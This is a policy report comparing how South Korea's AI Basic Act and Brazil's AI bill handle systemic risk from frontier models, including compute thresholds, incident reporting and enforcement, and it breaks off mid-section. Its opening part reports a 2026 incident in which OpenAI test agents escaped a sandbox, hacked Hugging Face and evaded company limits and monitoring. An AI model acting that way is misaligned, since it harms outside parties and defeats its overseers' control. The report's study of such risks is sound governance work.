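# How countries outside the EU and the US regulate systemic risks from advanced AI models

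## What systemic risk means and why it is hard for one country to regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, reading contracts or answering patients' questions, and other companies can build it into their own products. Only a few companies train frontier models. Most are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several are Chinese.

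A risk from an advanced AI model is systemic, in the broad sense, when the harm could spread across a market, a public service or a society. Legislators also use the terms "catastrophic" and "large-scale" risk, which do not always cover the same events. They are mostly concerned with four kinds of harm: help with biological or chemical weapons, the failure of a service that many people depend on, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

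One systemic risk is that a model could help someone make a weapon. If a person has the ingredients for a chemical agent but keeps failing at one step, a sufficiently capable model might tell him what he did wrong, much as an experienced chemist would, whereas a textbook will not. Another risk arises when many institutions depend on the same model. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax office all process their documents with one company's model, a faulty update could cause errors at all of them at once, even if nobody attacked them and they made no mistakes themselves.

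Both of those examples are hypothetical. Cyberattack and loss of control have a real one, and it is the same event.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems, so it had reduced their safeguards, but it had meant to keep them off the internet. According to Avcioglu's summary of the company's technical report in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026), the agents got onto the internet, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between July 11 and 13, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached systems belonging to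 other outside parties and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that the company did not know of the break-in until about a week after it happened. A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on June 27, Axios reports, but the staff on call decided that the test could go on.

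Much of this account comes from OpenAI's own report. The research institute METR independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, and its count was higher than the first accounts suggested. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the test. That explanation makes the event less sinister but not much more reassuring, because the people in charge had set a harmless goal and still lost track of what the agents were doing to reach it.

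The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that no customer could buy, so a law whose duties begin at public release would have applied too late. The problem also does not seem limited to one company, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Two legal definitions

The definition of systemic risk that goes with the EU AI Act's *Article 51* is a useful yardstick for other countries' laws. Its phrases do separate work:

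- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that, under the EU AI Act, match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a fault in a weak chatbot does not count, however many people use it.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
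- The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that others build on it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and can change the threshold.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or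 a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The Hugging Face break-in resembles the conduct on California's list, but the reported damage is far below the amounts the list specifies. The collapse of a shared service is not on that list, though the European wording is probably broad enough to include it.

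### Training compute and what it misses

Both laws rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain how to estimate it. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward from the error, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

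C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10^12 (one trillion) parameters on 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This is twelve times the European threshold and 20% above the Californian one.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 6% of the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. If the trillion-parameter model above used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold.

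A regulator who cannot see the model's design can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) works through both methods. The Commission accepts an estimate accurate to within 30%. For the example above, that margin gives a range of 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would be unclear whether the model exceeds California's threshold.

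Regulators accept this imprecision because the alternatives are worse. Erben and colleagues point out that compute tends to rise with capability, that developers can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it tracks cost and so leaves small firms alone. Compute does not measure danger, and they recommend using it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination.

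The compute count has gaps even for that purpose. Both laws count the developer's own fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. But fine-tuning can add considerable ability with few extra operations, so the total barely changes. Others may also fine-tune the model after its release, long after the developer has calculated the total. The Commission's counting rules also leave a gap when a small model learns from a large one, because the developer need not count the compute used to train the large one.

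Computing at the time of use is a bigger problem because training totals don't count it. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer, or tries many times and keeps the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computing when it runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the same worry but notes that an older model given 100,000 times more computing per answer may be unable to make good use of most of it. It tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them to benefit from heavy computing at the time of use.

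How serious the gap is depends on how much such methods can improve a small model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the study by Erben and colleagues, expected the gains from improvements after training to be limited and suggested that regulators allow a safety buffer of about a factor of ten. But by 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the link between compute and capability had weakened, partly because of computing at the time of use. A tenfold buffer would also not cover the hundredfold gap in Ansari's illustration.

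Training compute also does not measure what tools a model has or how many copies of it work together. Nobody could have worked out from the compute used to train OpenAI's research model what hundreds of agents with a shared message board could do. The European Commission accepts that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it designates the model as a systemic risk, but designating models on those grounds takes judgement and staff, and a compute threshold was supposed to reduce the need for both.

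Finally, a fixed threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, while their largest training runs keep growing. Erben and colleagues forecast 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, a range so wide that a regulator could hardly use it to plan staffing. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for initial sorting but insufficient on their own, which seems right. The same limits apply in South Korea, where a compute threshold helps determine which systems are subject to safety duties.

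### Rules on models, rules on uses and general law

A threshold of this kind belongs to a rule on models, which applies because of what a model is or can do, regardless of its use, and places duties mainly on the developer. A use-based rule applies because of the task. For example, it may require a company that sorts job applicants with an AI system to test the system for bias and keep a person in charge, but it would not apply to a company using the same model to write advertisements. General law, such as data protection, consumer protection, product liability and banking supervision, applies to AI because it applies to everyone.

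*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares five early AI laws and proposals, similarly distinguishes between a focus on technology and a focus on applications. It finds that China and the United States focus on technology, while the EU, Canada and Brazil mix the two. The technology label is broad, because a law about "generative AI" fits it even if the law treats a weak chatbot and a frontier model alike. The paper also separates binding law from voluntary guidance, and warns that calling both "regulation" gives the public a false sense of safety. Its example of voluntary guidance is the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach", which contained no binding requirements.

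Enforcement has so far come mostly from older fields of law. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) finds that it typically concerns data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and deceptive practices. Legislators did not write those rules with weapons or loss of control in mind.

The three kinds of rule apply differently to the Hugging Face incident. A rule on hiring or lending would not have applied, because nobody was using the models to hire or lend. A rule on models would have helped only if it covered testing before release. General law allowed states to investigate afterwards. In August the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

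### Models built in another country

Alabama is at least in the same country as OpenAI, but for most governments the engineers, the chips and the model's weights (the file that holds its parameters) are abroad. A Brazilian or Australian inspector has no authority to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. These governments have three main sources of leverage over a foreign developer.

A country's strongest tool for regulating foreign developers is access to its market. It can make compliance a condition of selling there, as the EU does. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives the example of an American company that could not sell its services in the EU because it had trained a model on a pirate website in Ukraine. This somewhat overstates the case, because the rule comes from a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily, and the binding force comes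 from the EU AI Act behind it. Market access is still a real source of influence, but it works best for a large market. A developer facing a strict law in a small country may not offer its newest model there, which leaves local users and businesses without it.

A government can also require foreign providers to appoint a local representative. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that the EU does this, exempting some openly released models but not those with systemic risk. The regulator then has a local contact to whom it can send questions and fines, but a representative with no authority over the engineers cannot stop a training run.

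Voluntary agreements can go further than either, because a company may show a government things that the government has no power to demand, such as an unreleased model. But the company can also withdraw its cooperation, usually without penalty.

All of these forms of control weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines, and there may be no seller to exclude from the market. Ansari notes that rules aimed at the large cloud companies would not cover such models.

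A harder problem, which no amount of market power removes, is that harm can come from a model that is not on sale. The attack on Hugging Face came from an OpenAI test environment. A country that had banned every OpenAI product would have been just as exposed, and might have first learned of the attack from the public announcement on July 21. Protection against that kind of harm depends on what the developer's home country requires and whether anyone has a duty to warn other countries.

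### Four questions for each country

Laws with similar titles can differ a great deal in what they do. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **How does the country define the risk?** A definition may list harms, set amounts as California does, or describe effects on society as the EU does. Some countries have no definition in law at all.
2. **Which models and companies do the rules cover?** The answer depends on the trigger (compute, capability, use or number of users), and on whether the rules reach foreign developers, openly released models and internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use or testing of a model before or without release.
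3. **What must a company do before harm occurs?** It may have to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights or report near misses. It may have to do nothing until someone complains.
4. **Who can check, and who can punish?** These are often different bodies. An AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models, may know a great deal about a model and have no power over its developer, while a regulator with the power to fine may never have examined one.

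## South Korea: safety duties set by a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses training compute to determine which AI developers owe safety duties. The National Assembly passed the Act on December 26, 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, through provisions on data centres, training data, support for start-ups and a presidential council on AI strategy. Officials told The Korea Herald in January 2026 that the Act's main purpose was to help the domestic AI sector grow. The safety duties for the most capable models are all in Article 32.

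Article 32 leaves most of the detail to lower-ranking rules. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the drafts of these rules that the ministry published in September 2025. An Enforcement Decree sets the compute threshold. Below the decree, a notice on safety specifies how a developer must carry out the duties, and non-binding guidelines add methods, examples and forms.

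The notice was late, and the ministry was still receiving comments on a draft on August 24, 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. For at least those seven months, developers had to rely on non-binding guidelines for much of the practical detail. In its comments, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a working group had finished reviewing the Act itself (BSA, 2026).

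### Which systems count as high-performance AI

The legal category for systems under Article 32 is high-performance AI. Under Article 24 of the decree, a system belongs to it only if it meets all of these criteria:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
- It applies state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It risks having a wide and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

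Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide to the finished decree, and BSA's comments both give the test in essentially this form. Andrew Eichen, who analyzed the decree and guidelines for the privacy association IAPP, also says that a system must meet every criterion. Some English summaries are less reliable on this point. The law firm Cooley mentions only compute, and Eichen gives the threshold in operations per second, which is a speed, although the decree counts total operations. Baker Botts wrote of systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, which suggests that a system could also qualify by designation, but the accounts of the finished decree don't mention this.

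A model must meet all three criteria to fall under the duties. Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and a model above it is still exempt if it fails either of the other two criteria, while any model below it is exempt however dangerous it is. The EU, by contrast, presumes that a model above its threshold is covered.

The extra criteria can therefore only exempt large but harmless models, such as one that an unsuccessful company trained at great expense. Most of the known weaknesses of compute thresholds involve models that fall below the threshold but can still become dangerous. Korea's test does not cover these models, because it considers risk only after a model has met the compute threshold.

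The EU AI Act regulates AI partly by application, but it also has a compute threshold for general-purpose models. Having a compute threshold therefore does not distinguish Korea from the EU, although The Korea Herald presented it that way and described the EU as regulating AI by application. Korean officials called their safety duties for frontier AI a world first, which may be true among individual countries but not if the EU is counted.

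The draft notice also defines "risk" as the possibility that AI will harm someone's life, physical safety or basic rights at any point in the system's lifecycle, together with how severe the harm could be. Unlike California's law, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The definition doesn't mention markets, but BSA points out that the basic rights in Korea's constitution include property, privacy, equality and the choice of an occupation. A model failure that cut off millions of people from their bank accounts could plausibly count as a wide and serious effect on property, although no regulator or court seems to have decided this.

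### High-impact AI is a separate category

The Act has another category with a confusingly similar name, high-impact AI, which is defined by use. It covers AI in listed areas where it can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. In the official English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI, separately from the safety obligation in Article 32.

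The listed areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear power, criminal investigation, hiring, lending, transport, public services and education. The government can add others by decree, according to the English translation by Georgetown University's CSET. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that critics of the draft decree complained that it added no areas and left out surveillance systems.

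Eichen explains that, under the guidelines, a system's classification depends both on whether it is used in a listed area and on whether that particular system could have a serious effect. Eichen adds that a system usually falls outside the category if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. For medical devices, the result depends on a separate classification in another law.

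| | High-performance AI | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of wide, serious harm | Use in a listed area with a potentially serious effect on life, safety or basic rights |
| Example | A frontier model that meets all the criteria, whatever its customers use it for | A system that decides loan applications without meaningful human review |
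| Who must act | Mainly the developer | The developer and the company that offers the service |
| What the ministry receives | Results of the safety measures, within a set time | Documents on request, which companies must keep for five years |

A single system can be subject to both the safety duties in Article 32 and the duties for high-impact AI. For example, if a bank used a frontier model to decide on loans, the model's developer might have to meet the safety duties, and the bank and the developer would share the duties for high-impact AI.

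A company must first judge for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry for confirmation if it is unsure. Eichen notes that the ministry's answer does not bind the courts. The Seoul Shinmun article *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry had received only a little over ten requests by September 2026. The ministry is rewriting the guidelines with more concrete criteria and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest.

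Article 32 is the part of the Act most relevant to systemic risk in the broad sense, although most of the public debate has been about high-impact AI and labels on AI-generated images.

### What developers of high-performance AI must do

A developer's first duty is to set up a programme that manages risk over the whole life of the system. Eichen describes the steps as the guidelines set them out:

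1. **Identify the risks.** The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system do harm.
2. **Assess them.** People from several disciplines judge how severe and how likely each risk is, how often it could occur and how well the company could manage it. They must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The developer has to document the assessment and update it every quarter.
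3. **Reduce them.** The developer ranks the risks and chooses a measure against each. Higher risks need approval at a higher level. It then repeats the assessment to see whether the measures worked.

The developer must also watch for safety incidents once the system is running. It must define what counts as an incident, monitor the system continuously, have a dedicated response team and train staff. Eichen's examples of incidents include illegal outputs, leaks of personal data, serious malfunctions and loss of control.

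Under the draft notice, a developer must tell the ministry about an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The developer must then report on its first response within seven days of that initial report, and submit a final report within 15 days of it. The final report must cover the cause, the extent of the damage, what the company has done about any remaining risk and how it will prevent a recurrence. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 draft had a more lenient deadline of seven days after a serious incident.

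Finally, the developer must submit the results of its risk management and its incident system to the ministry within three months of the finding that the system meets the criteria. It must submit again within one month if a change increases the risk or the developer discovers a new risk. The September 2025 draft also required yearly submissions.

Under this timetable, a developer could put a model on sale without prior approval and send in its documents weeks later. The published descriptions of the duties include no point at which the ministry must agree that the remaining risk is acceptable. The ministry gets a useful description of the developer's safety work, but the developer makes the decisions about safety and release.

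It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops and provides AI. Once a company offers a model, its duties also cover risks from the development stage. But it is hard to say that a company "provides" a model it never offers to anyone, such as the OpenAI research model in the Hugging Face incident. A Korean company could probably argue that an unreleased model falls outside Article 32.

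The 24-hour rule is also limited because the period starts only when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI, for example, noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, about a week after the break-in. Even if the Korean rule had applied, the first report would not have been due until July 20, and a company with worse monitoring would have had longer.

### When someone else changes the model

Under the draft notice, a company that substantially modifies AI so that it becomes high-performance AI takes on all the duties in Article 32, even if another company developed the original model. It must count all computing related to training toward the threshold, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but may leave out computing that did not materially improve the model's performance.

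BSA objects that the draft defines neither a substantial modification nor a material contribution to performance. It gives the example of a base model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold. If another company's fine-tuning brings the total above the threshold, that company must assess risks from the original training, although it has never seen the training data or the test results. The original developer has seen both but has no duties under Article 32.

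The allocation is odd, but fine-tuning alone will seldom produce this result. By the usual formula, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.006% of the threshold, so the base model would already have to be just below the threshold. Very heavy further training could add more compute, but few companies other than the frontier developers could afford it.

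BSA's objection is stronger when the modification affects risk. The guidelines' examples of significant changes include connecting a model to a high-impact system and using it in a wider range of settings. Suppose a model met the compute threshold but its developer had reasonably concluded that it posed no wide risk. A company that connected it to an electricity network could change that conclusion without further training, and might then be responsible for a model it did not build throughout the model's life cycle. BSA proposes limiting such a company's duties to the risks its own changes create. That seems sensible as long as somebody remains responsible for the base model, which the proposal does not ensure.

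BSA also wants the ministry to state that the duties apply to models, not to systems (applications that combine a model with other components). This would simplify the compute count, but it would also make it easier to overlook the tools and permissions that turn a model into an agent, because those are part of the system.

### Foreign developers and the limit on fines

The Act applies to AI from abroad if it affects users or the market in Korea. A foreign company with no address or office there must appoint a local representative if any of the following is true, according to Shin & Kim:

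- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million).
- Its AI products had more than a million Korean users a day on average during the last three months of the previous year.
- It has already been fined for ignoring a corrective order.

The representative submits the Article 32 results on the company's behalf and helps it comply with the rules on high-impact AI. The conditions are easy for a large foreign developer to meet, and the rule gives the ministry a contact in Korea.

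The penalty gives a developer little reason to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), which is probably less than the cost of employing one member of the independent risk team that the guidelines call for. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the fine is 0.003% of that revenue.

A developer that neglects its safety duties under Article 32 would face even this fine only if it then disobeyed an order from the ministry to correct the problem. Cooley's list of violations that carry fines does not include neglecting these duties. It covers failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection.

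Cooley says that the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. This is the more serious power, because losing the Korean market would matter much more to a large developer than a $20,300 fine. But a suspension only stops sales in Korea, and does not switch off a model in a foreign laboratory or recall published weights.

Only the ministry holds these powers, and it is also responsible for promoting the industry it supervises. The Act gives a legal basis to an AI Safety Institute, which assesses risks and develops standards but does not issue the orders or fines. Korea's privacy regulator, a separate body, has already acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek under data protection law.

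### What the grace period suspends

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, lasting until January 2027 or later. Commentators agree that it will not impose fines during this time, but they disagree about investigations and corrective orders. Eichen writes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders, and warns companies not to treat the year as a holiday. Shin & Kim, relying on the ministry's press releases, says that the grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders, except in very serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. According to The Korea Herald, officials at the ministry's briefing said that it would not investigate or impose sanctions during the grace period.

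Both accounts can be right. Eichen is correct about the law, because the Act gives the ministry its powers and an announcement does not take them away. But the account closest to the ministry's own statements is a better guide to what it intends to do. On that account, the ministry will intervene only if something goes badly wrong. It has also said that it may extend the period.

For frontier models, this means that nobody is likely to check a developer's assessment before harm occurs, even though Article 32 is meant to find the danger in advance. The exception for loss of life allows an investigation afterwards.

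### Does any model meet the test?

Two days before the Act took effect, the government told reporters that it believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for high-performance AI. Yet the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in training, more than four times the threshold.

An error in the estimate probably doesn't explain this. AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch's figure is an outside estimate, but it would have to be 4.6 times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold. If the true value were 30% lower, the margin the European Commission allows in its rules, Grok 3 would still be at about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

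The other criteria could explain why Grok 3 was excluded. xAI released it in February 2025, and newer models had overtaken it by January 2026, so the ministry could reasonably have decided that it was no longer state of the art. Or the ministry may have thought that it posed no risk of wide and serious harm. It is unclear from the reported statement which criterion Grok 3 failed to meet.

Neither explanation is fully satisfactory. If a model leaves the category when a better one appears, its developer's duties could lapse while many people still use it. Age also cannot explain why no model qualified, because some model is always the state of the art. The government is right only if every leading model of January 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP or posed no wide risk. The first is possible, because developers had begun to put more of their computing into later stages and into running models,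 but outsiders could not verify it. The second would set a very high bar for risk when developers themselves were warning about their models' capabilities.

The ministry probably could not verify it either. It can demand data and inspect companies, but it had just announced that it would refrain from investigations. The January statement is best read as the ministry's opinion at the time, since no published calculation supports it.

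The arrangement also makes it hard to see later changes in which models are covered. The submission deadline runs from the finding that a system meets the criteria, which implies that the developer normally makes this finding itself. The developer then sends the results to the ministry and does not have to publish them. BSA's comments of August 2026 discuss the duties at length but name no model to which they apply. This is weak evidence that nothing had changed since January, because a developer could have filed without announcing it.

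### Criticism of the threshold and the ministry's answer

Industry groups have criticised the compute threshold since before the Act took effect. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, praises the Act's support for industry but calls for changes to its "blunt regulatory triggers" and broad definitions. In the Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암*, 김 and 오마르 (2025) class the compute threshold, labelling and the designation of high-impact AI as process-based reporting duties, which they expect to create paperwork and waste resources without making companies more accountable.

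The complaint about cost is hard to accept for Article 32, since the government thought the article applied to nobody. The complaint about accountability is stronger, because a developer would write assessments, choose its own measures and report the results, and would face a fine of at most $20,300 for ignoring an order to improve. ITIF would narrow the Act in response, but it would be equally reasonable to give the ministry the staff and powers it needs to check what developers tell it.

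BSA mostly criticises vague terms, and its criticism of the incident reporting rules is persuasive. It is unclear whether the 24-hour reporting period starts when a company first suspects an incident, has good reason to believe one occurred, or confirms it. The draft also does not say whether the developer or the company running the service must report. Because "basic rights" are so broad in Korea, BSA fears that companies will report trivial errors and that the ministry will have to search through them for the dangerous ones. BSA also warns that companies may look for fewer risks if every risk that materialises becomes a reportable incident.

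BSA's proposed remedies are less convincing. It wants incidents limited to deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage, and wants the reporting duty to begin only once a company has confirmed an incident. A loss-of-control event that caused little damage would then go unreported, although it may be the warning a regulator needs. BSA also notes that California normally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A similar distinction in Korea would address much of BSA's complaint without narrowing the definition of an incident.

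Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters in January that the Act had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion. He also promised small companies help through a support desk. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to propose improvements. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them.

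However, 이 reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in September that Korea was in no position to slow development and should instead take responsibility for its speed.

### The amendments of 2026

The changes that have become law do little about frontier models. According to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), amendments that took effect on July 21 support groups that have difficulty using AI and require public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services.

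Members of the National Assembly have proposed more relevant changes. They introduced nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3, according to National Assembly figures cited in the iNews24 article *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). On August 7, seven were before the committee responsible for science and ICT, and two were still open for public comment.

The August 3 bill comes closest to addressing systemic risk. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argue that such threats are becoming real and that the current Act has no adequate system for managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats from them.

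A power to designate models could fix the main weakness of the present test. The government could act on a model's capabilities, even if the model was below 10^26 FLOP, without waiting for its developer to decide that it met the criteria. But the government would need evidence of those capabilities, which for a foreign model means either the developer's cooperation or independent testing. The EU's designation power has the same practical difficulty.

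The June 25 bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 other members, would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and to manage the risks of security failures and malfunctions when the agent connects to outside systems. The members introduced it about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Limits on authority are a sensible response to that kind of event, but OpenAI's agents got past the limits the company had set, so such a rule works only if someone tests whether the limits hold. A third bill, dated July 21, would require public institutions to carry out security reviews before they use AI and to control its access to their systems.

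On November 6, the presidential council on AI strategy adopted principles for all AI legislation, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The council was responding to an increase in bills that mention AI, from 170 in the entire previous four-year term of the National Assembly to 477 in the current term by October 19.

The council's main principle is that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before they propose new ones. The chief exception is defence and national security. The Act does not apply to them, so the council wants ministries to consider a separate law first. It would rather clarify existing rules for companies than add new duties. But it supports rapid legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot deal with.

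The August 3 bill fits some of these principles better than others. It amends the AI Basic Act, as the council prefers, but much of it concerns national security, which the council would handle elsewhere, and designation would bring new duties for companies. The government could cover public safety in the AI Basic Act and security threats in a separate law, but a frontier model that is good at cyberattacks would then fall under both. The principles guide the ministries' own proposals, and the National Assembly can still pass something else.

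The council also created task forces with deadlines. One on superintelligence must identify ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. Another on cyber resilience must produce a method for checking AI security and at least three scenarios in which AI data centres suffer several failures at once and recover, all by March 2027. These scenarios address the failure of shared services more directly than Article 32 does, and they do not depend on how much compute went into any one model.

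## Brazil: a bill that defines systemic risk through fundamental rights

Brazil's main AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, defines systemic risk and sets duties for developers whose systems pose it, but it is not yet law. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a rewritten version on December 10, 2024, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on March 17, 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

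Most of the bill regulates AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as autonomous weapons and some kinds of social scoring by the state, and places heavier duties on a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, medical diagnosis and the safety of water and electricity networks. A short section covers general-purpose and generative systems whatever their use, and it contains the duties for systemic risk.

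### What counts as systemic risk

Article 4 of the revised bill from Brazil's National Congress, dated December 19, 2024, defines systemic risk as potential harm from AI that is both general-purpose and generative. The harm must have, in English translation, "a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights".

Under the bill, a general-purpose system is one whose model learned from large-scale data and can do many different tasks, including tasks its developer did not train it for. Generative AI is a model designed to produce or significantly alter text, images, audio, video or software code. Read literally, the definition covers only systems that are both general-purpose and generative. But the drafting history suggests that the senators wanted to widen the rules. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur responsible for the bill's text, explains in *Complementação de Voto*,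 a report of December 3, 2024, that he accepted an amendment to extend the duties on general-purpose systems to generative ones. The ambiguity matters little for frontier models, which are usually both, but it could determine whether the rules cover a specialised image generator.

The harm has to affect fundamental rights. This is a broad category, because Brazil's constitution protects life, equality, security and property, as well as social rights such as health, education, work and social security. The bill sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, and it leaves "significant" undefined. Unlike the EU, it does not require the harm to spread from the model into other products.

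The definition contains no compute threshold or capability test, so Brazil avoids the main weakness of South Korea's rule, which misses dangerous models below its threshold. But developers cannot tell from the definition whether their models are covered, and regulators cannot use it to shortlist models to examine. It could even cover a mediocre chatbot that gives millions of people wrong pension advice. A legislature concerned about rights might well want to regulate that chatbot, but the chatbot has little in common with a model that can break into computer networks.

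### A cyberattack under both definitions

Suppose attackers use a model to find a flaw in a water company's control software and write code that exploits it, and two million people lose running water for three days. The model never processes anyone's personal data.

| Version of the attack | EU wording | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps shut off the water | Probably covered, as a large-scale harm to public health and safety | Probably covered, through the rights to life and health |
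| A much weaker model gives the same help | Probably not covered, because the risk must come from high-impact capabilities | Probably covered, because capability is irrelevant |
| A frontier model helps halt a stock exchange for a day | Probably covered, because the wording refers to effects on the market | Uncertain, because somebody would have to show a significant effect on a right such as property |

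Both definitions apply whether or not personal data is involved. A reader could easily mistake Brazil's bill for one that covers only misuse of data, because it gives the leading role to the data protection authority.

It is less clear whether the developer would identify the risk in advance. The bill requires it to base its first assessment on the purposes for which it can reasonably expect people to use the system, and few developers would include an attack on a waterworks. However, the assessment must also consider the bill's criteria for high-risk systems, which include a high potential for systemic damage, with cybersecurity as an example. A developer that ignored cyberattacks would therefore have a weak defence, although the bill would be clearer if it mentioned misuse directly.

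The list of banned uses does not fill this gap. Developers must take measures to prevent people from using their systems for banned purposes, but the list does not include cyberattacks or help with chemical and biological weapons.

### What developers would have to do

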